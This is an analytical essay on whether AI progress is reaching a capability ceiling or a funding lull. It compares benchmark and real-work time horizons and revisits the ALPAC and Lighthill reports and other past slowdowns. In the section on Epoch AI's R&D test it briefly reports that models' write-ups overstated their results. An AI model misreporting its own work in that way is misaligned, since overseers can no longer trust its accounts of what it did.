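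Naam attributes the gap to the way people build benchmarks. A computer has to be able to mark each answer right or wrong, so designers choose clear-cut tasks and leave out the messier parts of real work. The slow growth of OpenAI's real-world 80% time horizon means that the gap is also widening. Naam concludes that forecasters should start from real-world data now that companies publish them. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses this argument to answer people who expect very powerful AI soon because benchmark results are rising exponentially.

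Others had described the differences between benchmarks and real work before Naam could measure them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several that METR acknowledges: a computer scores every task, no other agents take part, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes are rarely penalized. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. METR's *Research Update* (2025) shows how work can pass a test and still be unusable. On 18 real tasks from two large software projects, agents often wrote code that functioned correctly but had poor test coverage, formatting or general quality.

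Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the project, and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, a job it records as 20 minutes could count as over three hours on METR's scale. Dividing the gaps by ten still leaves factors of about four at Google and three at OpenAI. Naam stresses that this convention can't explain the whole gap.

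Impossible tasks lower an 80% time horizon much more than a 50% one. The model in the first example of a time horizon had a 50% time horizon of two hours and an 80% time horizon of 30 minutes. If 15% of real requests fail whatever the model does, for example because the researcher left out a crucial fact, it has to succeed at 0.80 / 0.85 = 94% of the feasible requests to succeed at 80% of all requests. Its 80% time horizon then drops to seven and a half minutes, a quarter of what it was, while its 50% time horizon only drops to 84 minutes. Naam's result therefore depends on the correction for such requests, although his own checks suggest that other reasonable corrections wouldn't change the conclusions much.

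### Separating the level from the slope

Naam makes one claim about the length of tasks models can do and another about how fast that length is growing. Only slow growth would indicate a ceiling. If models' time horizon is 33 times shorter than the benchmark estimate but doubles just as fast, they reach each milestone five doublings later, a delay of less than two years at 4.3 months per doubling.

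We can roughly estimate the growth from OpenAI's published figures by fitting METR's S-shaped curve to them. If we treat the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, the curve gives these time horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

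OpenAI's own version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Over these seven months, that is 9.6 points, or 1.9 doublings by the five-point rule. The 50% time horizon on real work grew by 1.4 doublings, and the 80% time horizon by only 0.4. So Naam is right that the gap is widening. It grew by a factor of about 1.4 at 50% and almost 3 at 80%.

But the 80% figures are fragile because they lie far outside the range of the data. If agents had succeeded at 38% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would have been flatter. The 80% time horizon would have been 6.5 minutes, while the 50% time horizon would have been almost unchanged at about two hours. A better result on long tasks would have made Naam's preferred measure look much worse, as happened when METR tested alternative results for Claude Opus 4.6.

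Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of success rate. If both trends continued, models would complete one-month tasks half the time by about May 2029, but wouldn't reach 80% until around 2041. Neither date is reliable, since each comes from two success rates and seven months. Still, they show that Naam could be right about reliability while the models keep getting more capable. If the 80% time horizon barely grew for another year while research compute more than tripled, that would be good evidence of a ceiling on reliability. Such a ceiling would matter most for work that people can't easily check. METR notes that some tasks are worth handing over only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

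METR has tried to make its tests more like real work. For their November report, Kinniment and colleagues added open-ended tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of benchmarks, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed such tasks and wasn't surprised by the results.

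These results again show capability at only one point in time, and they won't show a rate of improvement until METR repeats the tasks with later models. A score of zero is also hard to interpret, because a model could improve a great deal before it produced one evaluation that METR wanted. A better method would be for the researchers to compare each new design with an older model's design, without knowing which is which. They could then detect progress even while all the designs were still too weak to use.

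### From more code to faster research

Most of the tasks in OpenAI's records come from people who already knew what they wanted done. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested a harder part of research by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. Even with thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results, so it is risky to grade agents by their own accounts of what they did.

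Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their scores can't be compared fairly with those of the first two, and the test can't show whether models are getting more inventive. To test that, Epoch AI would need a new, unpublished method for each generation of models. OpenAI's interviews with its researchers provide a hint. The researchers credited people with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had helped produce key insights for the pre-training of GPT-6.2 Astra.

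Programming gives much larger numbers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what this implies for research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and their output is

code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If AI helps only with the code, and every new line is as useful as the old ones, eight times as much code raises a researcher's output by a factor of 8^0.5 = 2.8. Research also needs compute. With Tadepalli's weight of 0.55 for labour, research as a whole goes 2.8^0.55 = 1.8 times as fast. The speedup would be smaller if the new lines were less useful.

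The new lines may well be less useful. In a METR trial, developers who were allowed to use AI wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines, with a central estimate of 1.83. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and that half of it might have very little value. The same formulas then give:

| Assumption | Increase in useful code | Increase in researchers' output | Increase in the pace of research |
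| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every line counts | 8-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| AI code is 1.83 times as long | 4.4-fold | 2.1-fold | 1.5-fold |
| It is 1.5 times as long, and half has little value | 2.7-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold |

Kwa still thinks researchers' output has probably more than doubled, with a central guess of about 2.5-fold. He argues that longer code can't explain most of the recent growth, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, when code output was only 2.5 times the old level. The increase to eightfold came afterwards.

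If each piece of code required a fixed amount of other work, researchers who spent half their time coding could at most double their output of code, however fast the AI was. An eightfold increase rules out this constraint, unless people are writing a lot of code just because it has become easy, as Kwa's colleagues report doing.

The amount of code is therefore a poor indicator of results. It could keep growing even if AI capability had reached a ceiling, as people generated more programs of less and less value. The models that the research produces are a better indicator. METR found that Anthropic's progress has sped up by a factor of about 1.9, which is near the top of the range in the table.

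### New proofs and unrepaired flaws

Mathematics provides the clearest results, because a proof of an open problem can't be copied from a leaked answer and a computer can check it. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The first version had 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. People have to understand a proof before they can build on it, and the shorter version makes that far more realistic.

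Errors do occur when nobody has checked the work by computer. After OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts in October, it withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. These 17 are 2.4% of the total. Even if ten times as many needed correction, more than three quarters would stand unchanged. Such results are strong evidence that high scores in mathematics reflect real ability.

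A shortage of new proofs would be weaker evidence for a ceiling, because once AI has solved the problems within its reach, the rest may be too hard for anyone. Mathematical problems are also unusually well defined, so solving them doesn't show that models can choose a research direction or work with an unclear request. New proofs could appear every month while the 80% time horizon at OpenAI stayed the same.

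In software security, a bottleneck in fixing flaws can look like a failure of AI capability. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Measuring AI's benefit by fixes instead of discoveries would make it look about 4% as large.

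Suppose maintainers can repair 100 flaws a month, and three successive models find 100, 200 and 400 a month. Repairs stay at 100 a month with all three models, so counting repairs would miss the improvement. But the backlog of unrepaired flaws grows by 100 a month with the second model and by 300 with the third. If the models had stopped improving after the first, the backlog wouldn't grow.

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the number of recorded flaws has more than doubled, which VulnCheck attributes mostly to AI, while the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. The number of exploited flaws must therefore have roughly doubled too, which suggests that the additional flaws aren't all trivial ones that maintainers would be right to ignore. Repairs can also speed up where a company has the staff. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws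 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*.

A still slower repair has begun in cryptography. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, describes a joint statement by US security agencies on recent advances in breaking codes and systems. Eight large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, are urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The move requires organisations to replace software and equipment, so for a long time a count of finished replacements would be little use for judging AI.

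In each domain, the forecaster should count work as soon as a person or program other than the model confirms it. In security, that means counting a flaw once another person has reproduced it, and in mathematics, counting a proof once a computer has checked it. Programming is harder to measure because review tests quality but also creates a backlog. The forecaster should count only the changes that reviewers reject against the model, not those still awaiting review.

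### A rule for declaring a failure to convert

AI research should decide the matter, because it is messier than mathematics and has the best data. A forecaster can declare a failure to convert if all of these conditions hold in the year to October 2027:

1. The top ECI score rises by at least 10 points.
2. OpenAI's agents still complete fewer than 55% of two-to-four-hour tasks and fewer than 45% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, when OpenAI uses the same method and the same mix of tasks as in October 2026.
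3. Google's or Anthropic's records of real work also show little improvement.
4. People who inspect a sample of the failures find that the models caused them, and not missing information, broken tools or a wait for review.

If the odds of success rose 2.7-fold over the year, OpenAI's two rates would reach 70% and 59%. At half that pace on a logarithmic scale, which is about a 1.6-fold rise, they would reach 58% and 47%, so the thresholds correspond to slightly less than half the pace. If OpenAI stops publishing the figures, the test is void, because a company has more reason to publish good numbers than bad ones.

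Mathematics and security then help show how far the failure extends. Earlier in 2026, METR counted three problems from well-known lists that AI had solved. If AI still solves at least that many during the year, and people keep confirming more of the flaws it finds, the ceiling applies only to messier work. If new proofs stop appearing and AI also finds fewer flaws, even though maintainers have cleared their backlog, current methods have probably stopped producing gains more generally.

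A funding lull could produce the same pattern if developers ration the compute available to users. Suppose an agent solves a task in 30% of its attempts and can tell when it has succeeded. With enough compute for three attempts, it succeeds 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the time. If the developer cuts the allowance to one attempt, the success rate drops to 30%, though the model hasn't changed. Benchmark scores could keep rising, since a company short of money can still afford the full allowance for a few tests.

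Rationing may also push users towards weaker models. When OpenAI restricted where researchers could run its Astra models in August 2026, for security reasons, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59% within a week, and work on other models used about 85% of the freed chips. A shortage of money could have a similar effect on customers and researchers who use agents.

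Before declaring a failure to convert, the forecaster should check whether developers have tightened usage limits, raised prices or moved users to smaller models. The most reliable check is to rerun a sample of the failed tasks with the best available model and the previous year's compute allowance. If most now succeed, users were short of compute and the models had not reached a ceiling.

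## Running the procedure on past slowdowns

We can apply these rules to what people knew during earlier slowdowns and compare the verdict with what happened later. AI research disappointed its backers and lost much of its funding in two periods known as AI winters, which began around 1970 and in the late 1980s. In November 2024 and August 2025, by contrast, many people concluded that AI had hit a wall while companies were spending more on it than ever.

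### The order-of-events test

If results and funding both fall, the order-of-events test is to check which fell first, and whether progress resumed once money returned or only once researchers had new methods.

| | Progress resumed with money alone | Progress resumed only with new methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Results stalled before the cuts | Funders lost patience too early | Ceiling |
| Cuts came before the stall | Funding lull | Both |

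Faster computers complicate the test because they are an input rather than a method. If an old method starts to work on a computer a thousand times faster, it previously lacked compute, and a bigger budget might have produced the same result sooner.

### Machine translation in the United States

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating simple Russian sentences into English. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation then paid for about a decade of research before asking for a review. The National Academy of Sciences published the review in 1966 as *Language and Machines*, usually called the ALPAC report after the initials of its committee. The report concluded that no computer had usefully translated general scientific text without human help, and that none would soon.

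Lack of money doesn't explain this, because the government had spent about $20 million over ten years and the committee's papers describe a funding cut as still in the future.

Comparing generations of systems is harder. The committee printed output from four recent systems beside sentences from the 1954 demonstration and remarked that the old ones were more readable. One recent system had translated the term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". But the demonstrators had picked simple sentences in 1954, while the newer systems were given an ordinary article on space biology. The systems may well have improved in between, but a forecaster couldn't have told without a common set of texts.

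A reading test from 1965 provides better evidence, because it compared machine and human translations of the same Russian documents. The table shows how much worse readers did with the machine versions:

| Version | Field | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw machine output | Physics | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Raw machine output | Earth sciences | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
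| Output corrected by an editor | Physics | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Output corrected by an editor | Earth sciences | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

The machines were clearly below human level at a task that people can do. The test covers only one date, so it can't show a stall by itself. But the Georgetown team still needed editors in 1962, after eight years of work, and its edited translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones.

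Translation also gives fast feedback, since anyone who reads both languages can check a page in minutes, and research had failed to produce practical results there too. The US Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for machine translation with editing, compared with $33 for outside contractors. The machine system took 109 days on an average document, while contractors would have needed about 78 days for a 10,000-word article.

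A forecaster in 1966 should therefore have reported a probable ceiling on the methods of the day. Victor Yngve, a leading researcher at MIT, agreed that the work had reached a "semantic barrier", because machines would have to understand what they were translating. He was still convinced that automatic translation would become practical one day. The forecaster could not have used the growth ratio, because the government had no reliable way to measure translation quality.

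The funders had a second reason to stop, unrelated to capability. About 500 translators had registered with the employment service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. The committee wrote that it might have taken a different attitude if there had been a pressing need, so the cut was partly a funding lull.

The cut was also deeper than the committee wanted. Its chairman, John Pierce, proposed spending $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics, more than the average of $2 million a year that machine translation and related work had received. According to a covering letter, people feared that readers would otherwise end support for the whole field. Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the report ended substantial US funding of machine translation for about twenty years.

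Results had stalled before the cuts, but the order of events is less clear than the dates suggest. Nelson (1967) found that few US institutions had machine-translation projects soon after the report came out. The committee had settled its conclusions by August 1965, fifteen months before publication, so the agencies could have acted on them early. Some groups may also have given up on their own.

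The recovery is clearer evidence of a ceiling. At the end of the 1980s, IBM researchers began to translate with statistics learned from large collections of existing translations, and most later progress built on learning from data. Before then, hand-written rules had produced some useful systems, such as Systran, which the US Air Force adopted in 1970 and the European Commission bought a few years later. But these systems improved slowly and with great effort, as one would expect near a ceiling where each improvement takes more work than the last.

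### The Lighthill report in Britain

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research when it asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months on it and finished in July 1972. The council published his survey and researchers' replies to it in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill found respectable progress in automation for specific purposes and in computer models of the brain. He was scathing about the work meant to connect the two, a category he called "building robots" that included general problem-solving programs. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that this work was basic research into the mechanisms of intelligence, with its own aims.

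Lighthill's main explanation was the combinatorial explosion. As a problem gets larger, the number of possibilities a program has to consider grows so fast that, in his view, it quickly cancels any gain from faster computers. In this report's terms, he expected the growth ratio to collapse.

Chess shows what was wrong with that. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking one move further ahead, by either player, takes about 35 times as much computing. A good program can skip hopeless lines, which at best reduces the factor to about 6. A thousandfold speed-up then lets the program search only log 1,000 / log 6 = 3.9 moves further, but the next thousandfold speed-up adds another 3.9. Because computers were getting exponentially faster, the number of moves programs could look ahead grew steadily.

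In 1972 the best chess programs played like good club amateurs, and masters beat them easily. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It still combined deep search with an evaluation of positions that drew on human expertise, much as Lighthill had described. But its special chips examined about 200 million positions a second, which shows that earlier programs had been short of compute.

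Lighthill was more accurate elsewhere. He reported a general view that systems able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge were unrealistic before the end of the century, which turned out to be right. Programs that recognise handwriting and ordinary speech well needed methods that learn from examples as well as faster machines.

The order-of-events test points towards a ceiling, because results had disappointed before British funding fell. The evidence on inputs is less clear. Researchers at Edinburgh were pressing for the DEC-10, an American computer that most of their US colleagues already used, so their equipment may have held British groups back. But Lighthill found disenchantment with robots at centres worldwide, including those with better machines. A forecaster in 1973 should have leaned towards a ceiling for general-purpose programs, but left chess undecided until someone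 had tried it with much more compute.

Lighthill's evidence would have been hard to check. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy complained that Lighthill was new to the field and cited researchers but no specific papers. Lighthill also judged much of the work against its researchers' early hopes, some of them wild. Even in 1972, scientists were writing to him about an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s. A field can improve steadily and still fall short of such hopes.

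He also foresaw that continued failure would lose the field prestige and then funding, and he wrote this for the council that provided the funding. British confidence in AI stayed low for almost a decade, according to the overview published with Lighthill and colleagues. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) compares the controversy to today's dispute over whether AI is a technological leap or a financial bubble.

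### Expert systems and the second winter

AI funding recovered in the early 1980s. Britain's Alvey programme took up knowledge-based systems after a review in September 1982. Japan started its Fifth Generation project that year, and the US defence research agency DARPA followed with Strategic Computing in 1983. Much of the excitement was about expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists.

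The method of building detailed knowledge into a program existed before funding returned. Lighthill had praised Dendral, a program that works out the structure of chemicals, and credited its success to the detailed knowledge its developers had put in. Funders became enthusiastic only after companies had seen results. The best-known example was XCON, which Digital Equipment used from 1980 to check and complete orders for its computers. So one can argue that the return of funding caused progress to resume, or the reverse.

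The market for Lisp machines, computers built specially for AI programs, collapsed in 1987, partly because ordinary workstations had become fast enough to run the same programs for less money. The price of a fixed capability was still falling, which is evidence against a general lack of progress. The collapse would have looked like a funding lull to anyone who tracked sales of AI hardware.

Expert systems failed on cases their rules didn't cover, and each new rule could interfere with existing ones. XCON grew to thousands of rules, and Digital had to change many of them every year as its products changed. DARPA also cut back around 1987, under a new head of computing research who doubted that expert systems would lead much further.

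On this evidence, the best conclusion in 1988 would have been, with low confidence, that both a capability ceiling and reduced investment were slowing progress. Companies knew what it cost to maintain their rules, but no common test showed whether expert systems in general had stopped improving. Later progress came mainly from programs that learn from data, running on much faster chips. Hardly anyone gave rule-based methods a comparable increase in resources, so this later progress can't prove that those methods had reached their limit.

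### When each decline feeds the other

The order of events is a weak guide when funders react to results and researchers depend on funders. Suppose funders respond to any shortfall in last year's results with an equal cut, and every 10% cut lowers results by 5%. In one history, a ceiling keeps results 10% below trend before any cuts. In the other, the methods work as well as ever, but funders keep budgets 20% below trend for reasons of their own. All the figures are relative to trend:

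| Year | Results in both histories | Funding when a ceiling starts the decline | Funding when a cut starts the decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −10% | 0% | −20% |
| 2 | −15% | −10% | −30% |
| 3 | −17.5% | −15% | −35% |

Results are the same in both histories. A forecaster with records from the first year could see whether funding had already fallen when results did. If the records start in the second year, funding and results are both already down, and the forecaster can't tell which fell first.

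The size of the cut still helps to tell a ceiling from a slowdown in investment. In the second year, results fall 15% short. A 10% cut explains 5 points of that shortfall and leaves 10 for the ceiling, while a 30% cut explains all of it. The growth ratio relies on the same reasoning, so it can work where the order of events doesn't. But the forecaster has to know how strongly results depend on money, and nobody had measured that in 1966 or 1973.

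Expectations can reverse the order in which funding and results fall. Researchers who expect a funding cut may leave before it happens, so results fall first even though money is the cause. Funding can also fall first when the methods are the cause, because funders who expect a ceiling may cut before results stall.

The question about recovery also takes too long to answer. It took about twenty years in American machine translation and nearly ten in British AI. A forecaster in the middle of a slowdown can therefore use the order-of-events test only to supplement direct measurements of inputs and results.

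### The wall of November 2024

Inputs are much easier to judge in the recent cases. In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Bloomberg reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic.

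A slowdown in investment was easy to rule out. That same month, Nvidia reported that its quarterly data-centre revenue had more than doubled in a year, to $30.8 billion. According to later estimates, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold during 2024.

A ceiling looked more plausible, since three leading developers seemed to have the same problem. But OpenAI had released its first reasoning model in September, two months before the reports. The rule for flattening requires that no leading developer still has a model on the old trend, so a forecaster had to test the new kind of model before concluding that capability had flattened.

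Some people in the industry made the distinction immediately. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a conference that pre-training had hit a wall but that progress in AI had not, according to Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there that he had seen nothing that led him to expect a slowdown. Both expected progress to continue, but only Wang's view allowed for disappointing results from larger training runs.

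The indicators would have supported Wang in stages:

| Evidence | When it arrived | What it could show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI reports over 25% for o3 on FrontierMath, where most models scored about 2% | December 2024 | Reasoning might bring large gains |
| Epoch AI measures about 10% for the released o3 | April 2025 | The gain was real but smaller |
| Reasoning and non-reasoning models separate clearly on the ECI | About August 2025 | The disappointment was specific to one method |

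The last date comes from the growth rates given earlier, 14 ECI points a year with reasoning and 6 without. The difference of 8 points a year equals about 1.6 doublings of the time horizon, so the gap takes ten and a half months to reach 1.4 doublings, enough to stand out from the scatter. Counting from September 2024, that is the end of July 2025. Reasoning also brought a one-off jump, so a forecaster might have noticed the change sooner.

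"Wall" was too strong a word even for pre-training. Orion, whose gains had matched expectations, was the model OpenAI released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Models without reasoning also kept improving, so the limit was on how much pre-training alone was worth paying for.

IBM's *What's next for AI?* quotes the business professor Seyed Emadi, who said that in 2025 "we stopped making models bigger and started making them wiser." It also describes a scare about investment that January, when Nvidia's share price fell 17% in a day after the Chinese company DeepSeek matched Western models with about a tenth of their training compute. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US spending on AI compute grew by 142% that year, though a forecaster who relied on share prices might have expected a lull.

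### The reception of GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Marcus and other critics treated the botched launch as a sign that progress had stopped. Investment was again growing fast, but GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, so the launch didn't test the effect of training on a much larger scale.

GPT-5's time horizon wasn't weak either. METR estimated 92 minutes for o3, released in April, and 137 minutes for GPT-5, an increase of 0.57 doublings in 3.7 months. The old trend of one doubling every seven months implied 0.53, so GPT-5 was slightly ahead of it. GPT-5 was 0.29 doublings behind a trend of one doubling every 4.3 months, well within the normal scatter of half a doubling.

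People may have been disappointed by GPT-5 because they remembered GPT-4. METR had estimated GPT-4's time horizon at about five minutes, so GPT-5 was nearly five doublings ahead. But OpenAI had released several models in between, and users who already had o3 saw a gain of only about half a doubling. More frequent releases make each step smaller even when the pace of progress is the same.

A forecaster using the rule for flattening would not have raised an alarm in August 2025. By December, about four months later, METR had estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, at 4 hours 49 minutes, just over twice GPT-5's. Progress had therefore neither reached a ceiling nor entered a lull in August.

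### How often people have announced a ceiling

There were other false alarms. In March 2022 Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. In October 2023 Bill Gates told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that there were many reasons to think GPT technology had reached a plateau, though he said he might be wrong. The S-curve that Ge and colleagues published in February 2026 is another example.

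| Date | Claim | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2022 | Deep learning is hitting a wall | GPT-4 appeared a year later, though reliability remained a problem |
| October 2023 | GPT models have reached a plateau | The longest time horizon passed two hours within two years |
| November 2024 | Larger models have stopped paying off | Partly right about pre-training, but overall progress sped up |
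| August 2025 | GPT-5 shows that progress has stalled | The time horizon doubled within four months |
| February 2026 | Progress has passed the midpoint of an S-curve | New models exceeded the curve's ceiling |

If we read all five as claims about AI in general, none was right. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from few cases, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives the next such claim a 1 / 7 (14%) chance of being right. But several of these claims rest on the same worry about larger models, so they aren't fully independent. If they amount to three separate cases, the chance is 1 / 5, or 20%. Both numbers are only starting points, because the list is also a selection of well-known claims.

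Some claims are too vague or too recent to judge. In late 2024, three guests on IBM's podcast *Mixture of Experts* (2024) doubted that anyone would open a cluster of a million AI chips within three years. One of them, Naveen Rao, expected investors to become more cautious about returns. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100 chips, but it came from newer chips at several sites. The guests' forecast runs until late 2027, and whether it proves right may depend on how one counts chips. Ruthenis's bear case is also largely unsettled, despite its failed predictions about mathematics.

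Past false alarms show that an announcement of a ceiling is weak evidence for one. Suppose the chance that a prominent person announces a ceiling in any given year is 95% if there is one and 80% if there isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.19, and an announcement raises a 20% chance of a ceiling only to 23%. A measured fall in the growth ratio, with the likelihood ratio of 6 used earlier, would raise the same 20% chance to 60%.

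However, the record can't prove the next claim wrong. If people announce a wall every year and a real one arrives in the tenth, they will have been wrong nine times before being right. The earlier claims also concerned smaller models, and developers may run short of data or money at a scale nobody has reached before.

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) similarly treat a limitation measured in a study as evidence about one model on one date. They note that since 2019, later models have overcome such limitations within months, but accept that this trend could stop.

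### Forecasts that were too slow

Numerical predictions are easier to grade than claims that AI has hit a wall. In October, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of numerical predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters, people with the best records in predicting world events, had underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

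| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
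| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| A famous unsolved mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The mathematics forecast was off by 28 years. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

The errors went in both directions. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, but events have moved only 70% to 90% as fast as in its scenario. Most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment yet. The correction of FrontierMath explains part of the gap between forecasts and scores on that benchmark, but the 40% score at the end of 2025 came before the correction and had already beaten Todd's forecast a year early.

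Todd says his forecasts missed partly because he didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so many of them fell between the old pace and the new one. He also underrated gains at low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is similar in size to a rise from 10% to 20%, because each roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer.

His findings are a good reason to distrust the common intuition that AI must be about to slow down, but they don't rule out a recent slowdown. Most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of 3 hours by December 2026. Models reached it in April, so the forecast would have been too pessimistic even if progress had stopped the next day. To detect a stall, one has to compare new results with the trend rather than with old forecasts, which may have been far below it.

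### The AI100 report as a live claim

The latest prominent claim about limits is from November 2026. Every five years, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field. In *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, Constantin (2026) writes that this year's panel of 12 believes developers are running short of new high-quality data and that compute for the leading models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

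The panel's own summary is milder than that headline. In *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, Smith (2026) lists among the panel's main points that constraints on data and compute are moving the frontier towards reasoning, and that the next five years should be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues. So the panel is describing a limit on one way of making progress, as Wang did in 2024.

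This also removes most of the apparent conflict with Stanford HAI's own *2026 AI Index Report*, which finds that AI capability is accelerating. Capability can accelerate even as one source of progress runs out. However, one of the report's examples, a rise to nearly 100% on SWE-bench Verified, is weak because OpenAI found faulty grading and leaked answers in that test.

Of the panel's two constraints, only a shortage of good data would be a ceiling on pre-training, because larger training runs would then improve models less. If larger runs would still improve models but investors won't fund them, the result is a funding lull. The panel also observes that AI "is not yet paying its way". That could eventually cause a lull, but profit figures are poor evidence of a ceiling.

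The summaries of the panel's findings contain no thresholds or deadlines, so a forecaster has to add them. These would make the claim testable by the end of 2028:

| Part of the claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data are running short | Without written reasoning, top models gain less than 1.5 ECI points per doubling of compute | They still gain 3 points or more |
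| Compute costs too much | The largest training run grows less than ninefold in two years | It grows at least 16-fold |
| Reasoning and better algorithms take over | The top ECI score rises by at least 14 points in two years | It rises by less, although research compute at least doubles each year |

The thresholds in the first row are the recent gain of about 3 points per doubling among models without reasoning, and half that rate. Results between the thresholds would leave the question open. In the second row, that range is growth of three- to fourfold a year, which could occur just because training runs stopped getting longer. If developers don't disclose enough for Epoch AI to estimate their largest runs, that part of the test can't be used. The forecaster should also check chip prices and export controls before attributing slow growth to cost.

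The result in the last row could show that the panel was too optimistic. If reasoning and better algorithms don't make up for weaker gains from scaling, the limit applies to current methods in general, and the headline about running out of road will have been more accurate than the panel's summary. If training runs keep growing and producing gains, the panel will have been too pessimistic, repeating the error of AI insiders who underestimated how far scaling would go. Michael Wooldridge, the panel's chair, planned to discuss that error in a November talk, according to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026).
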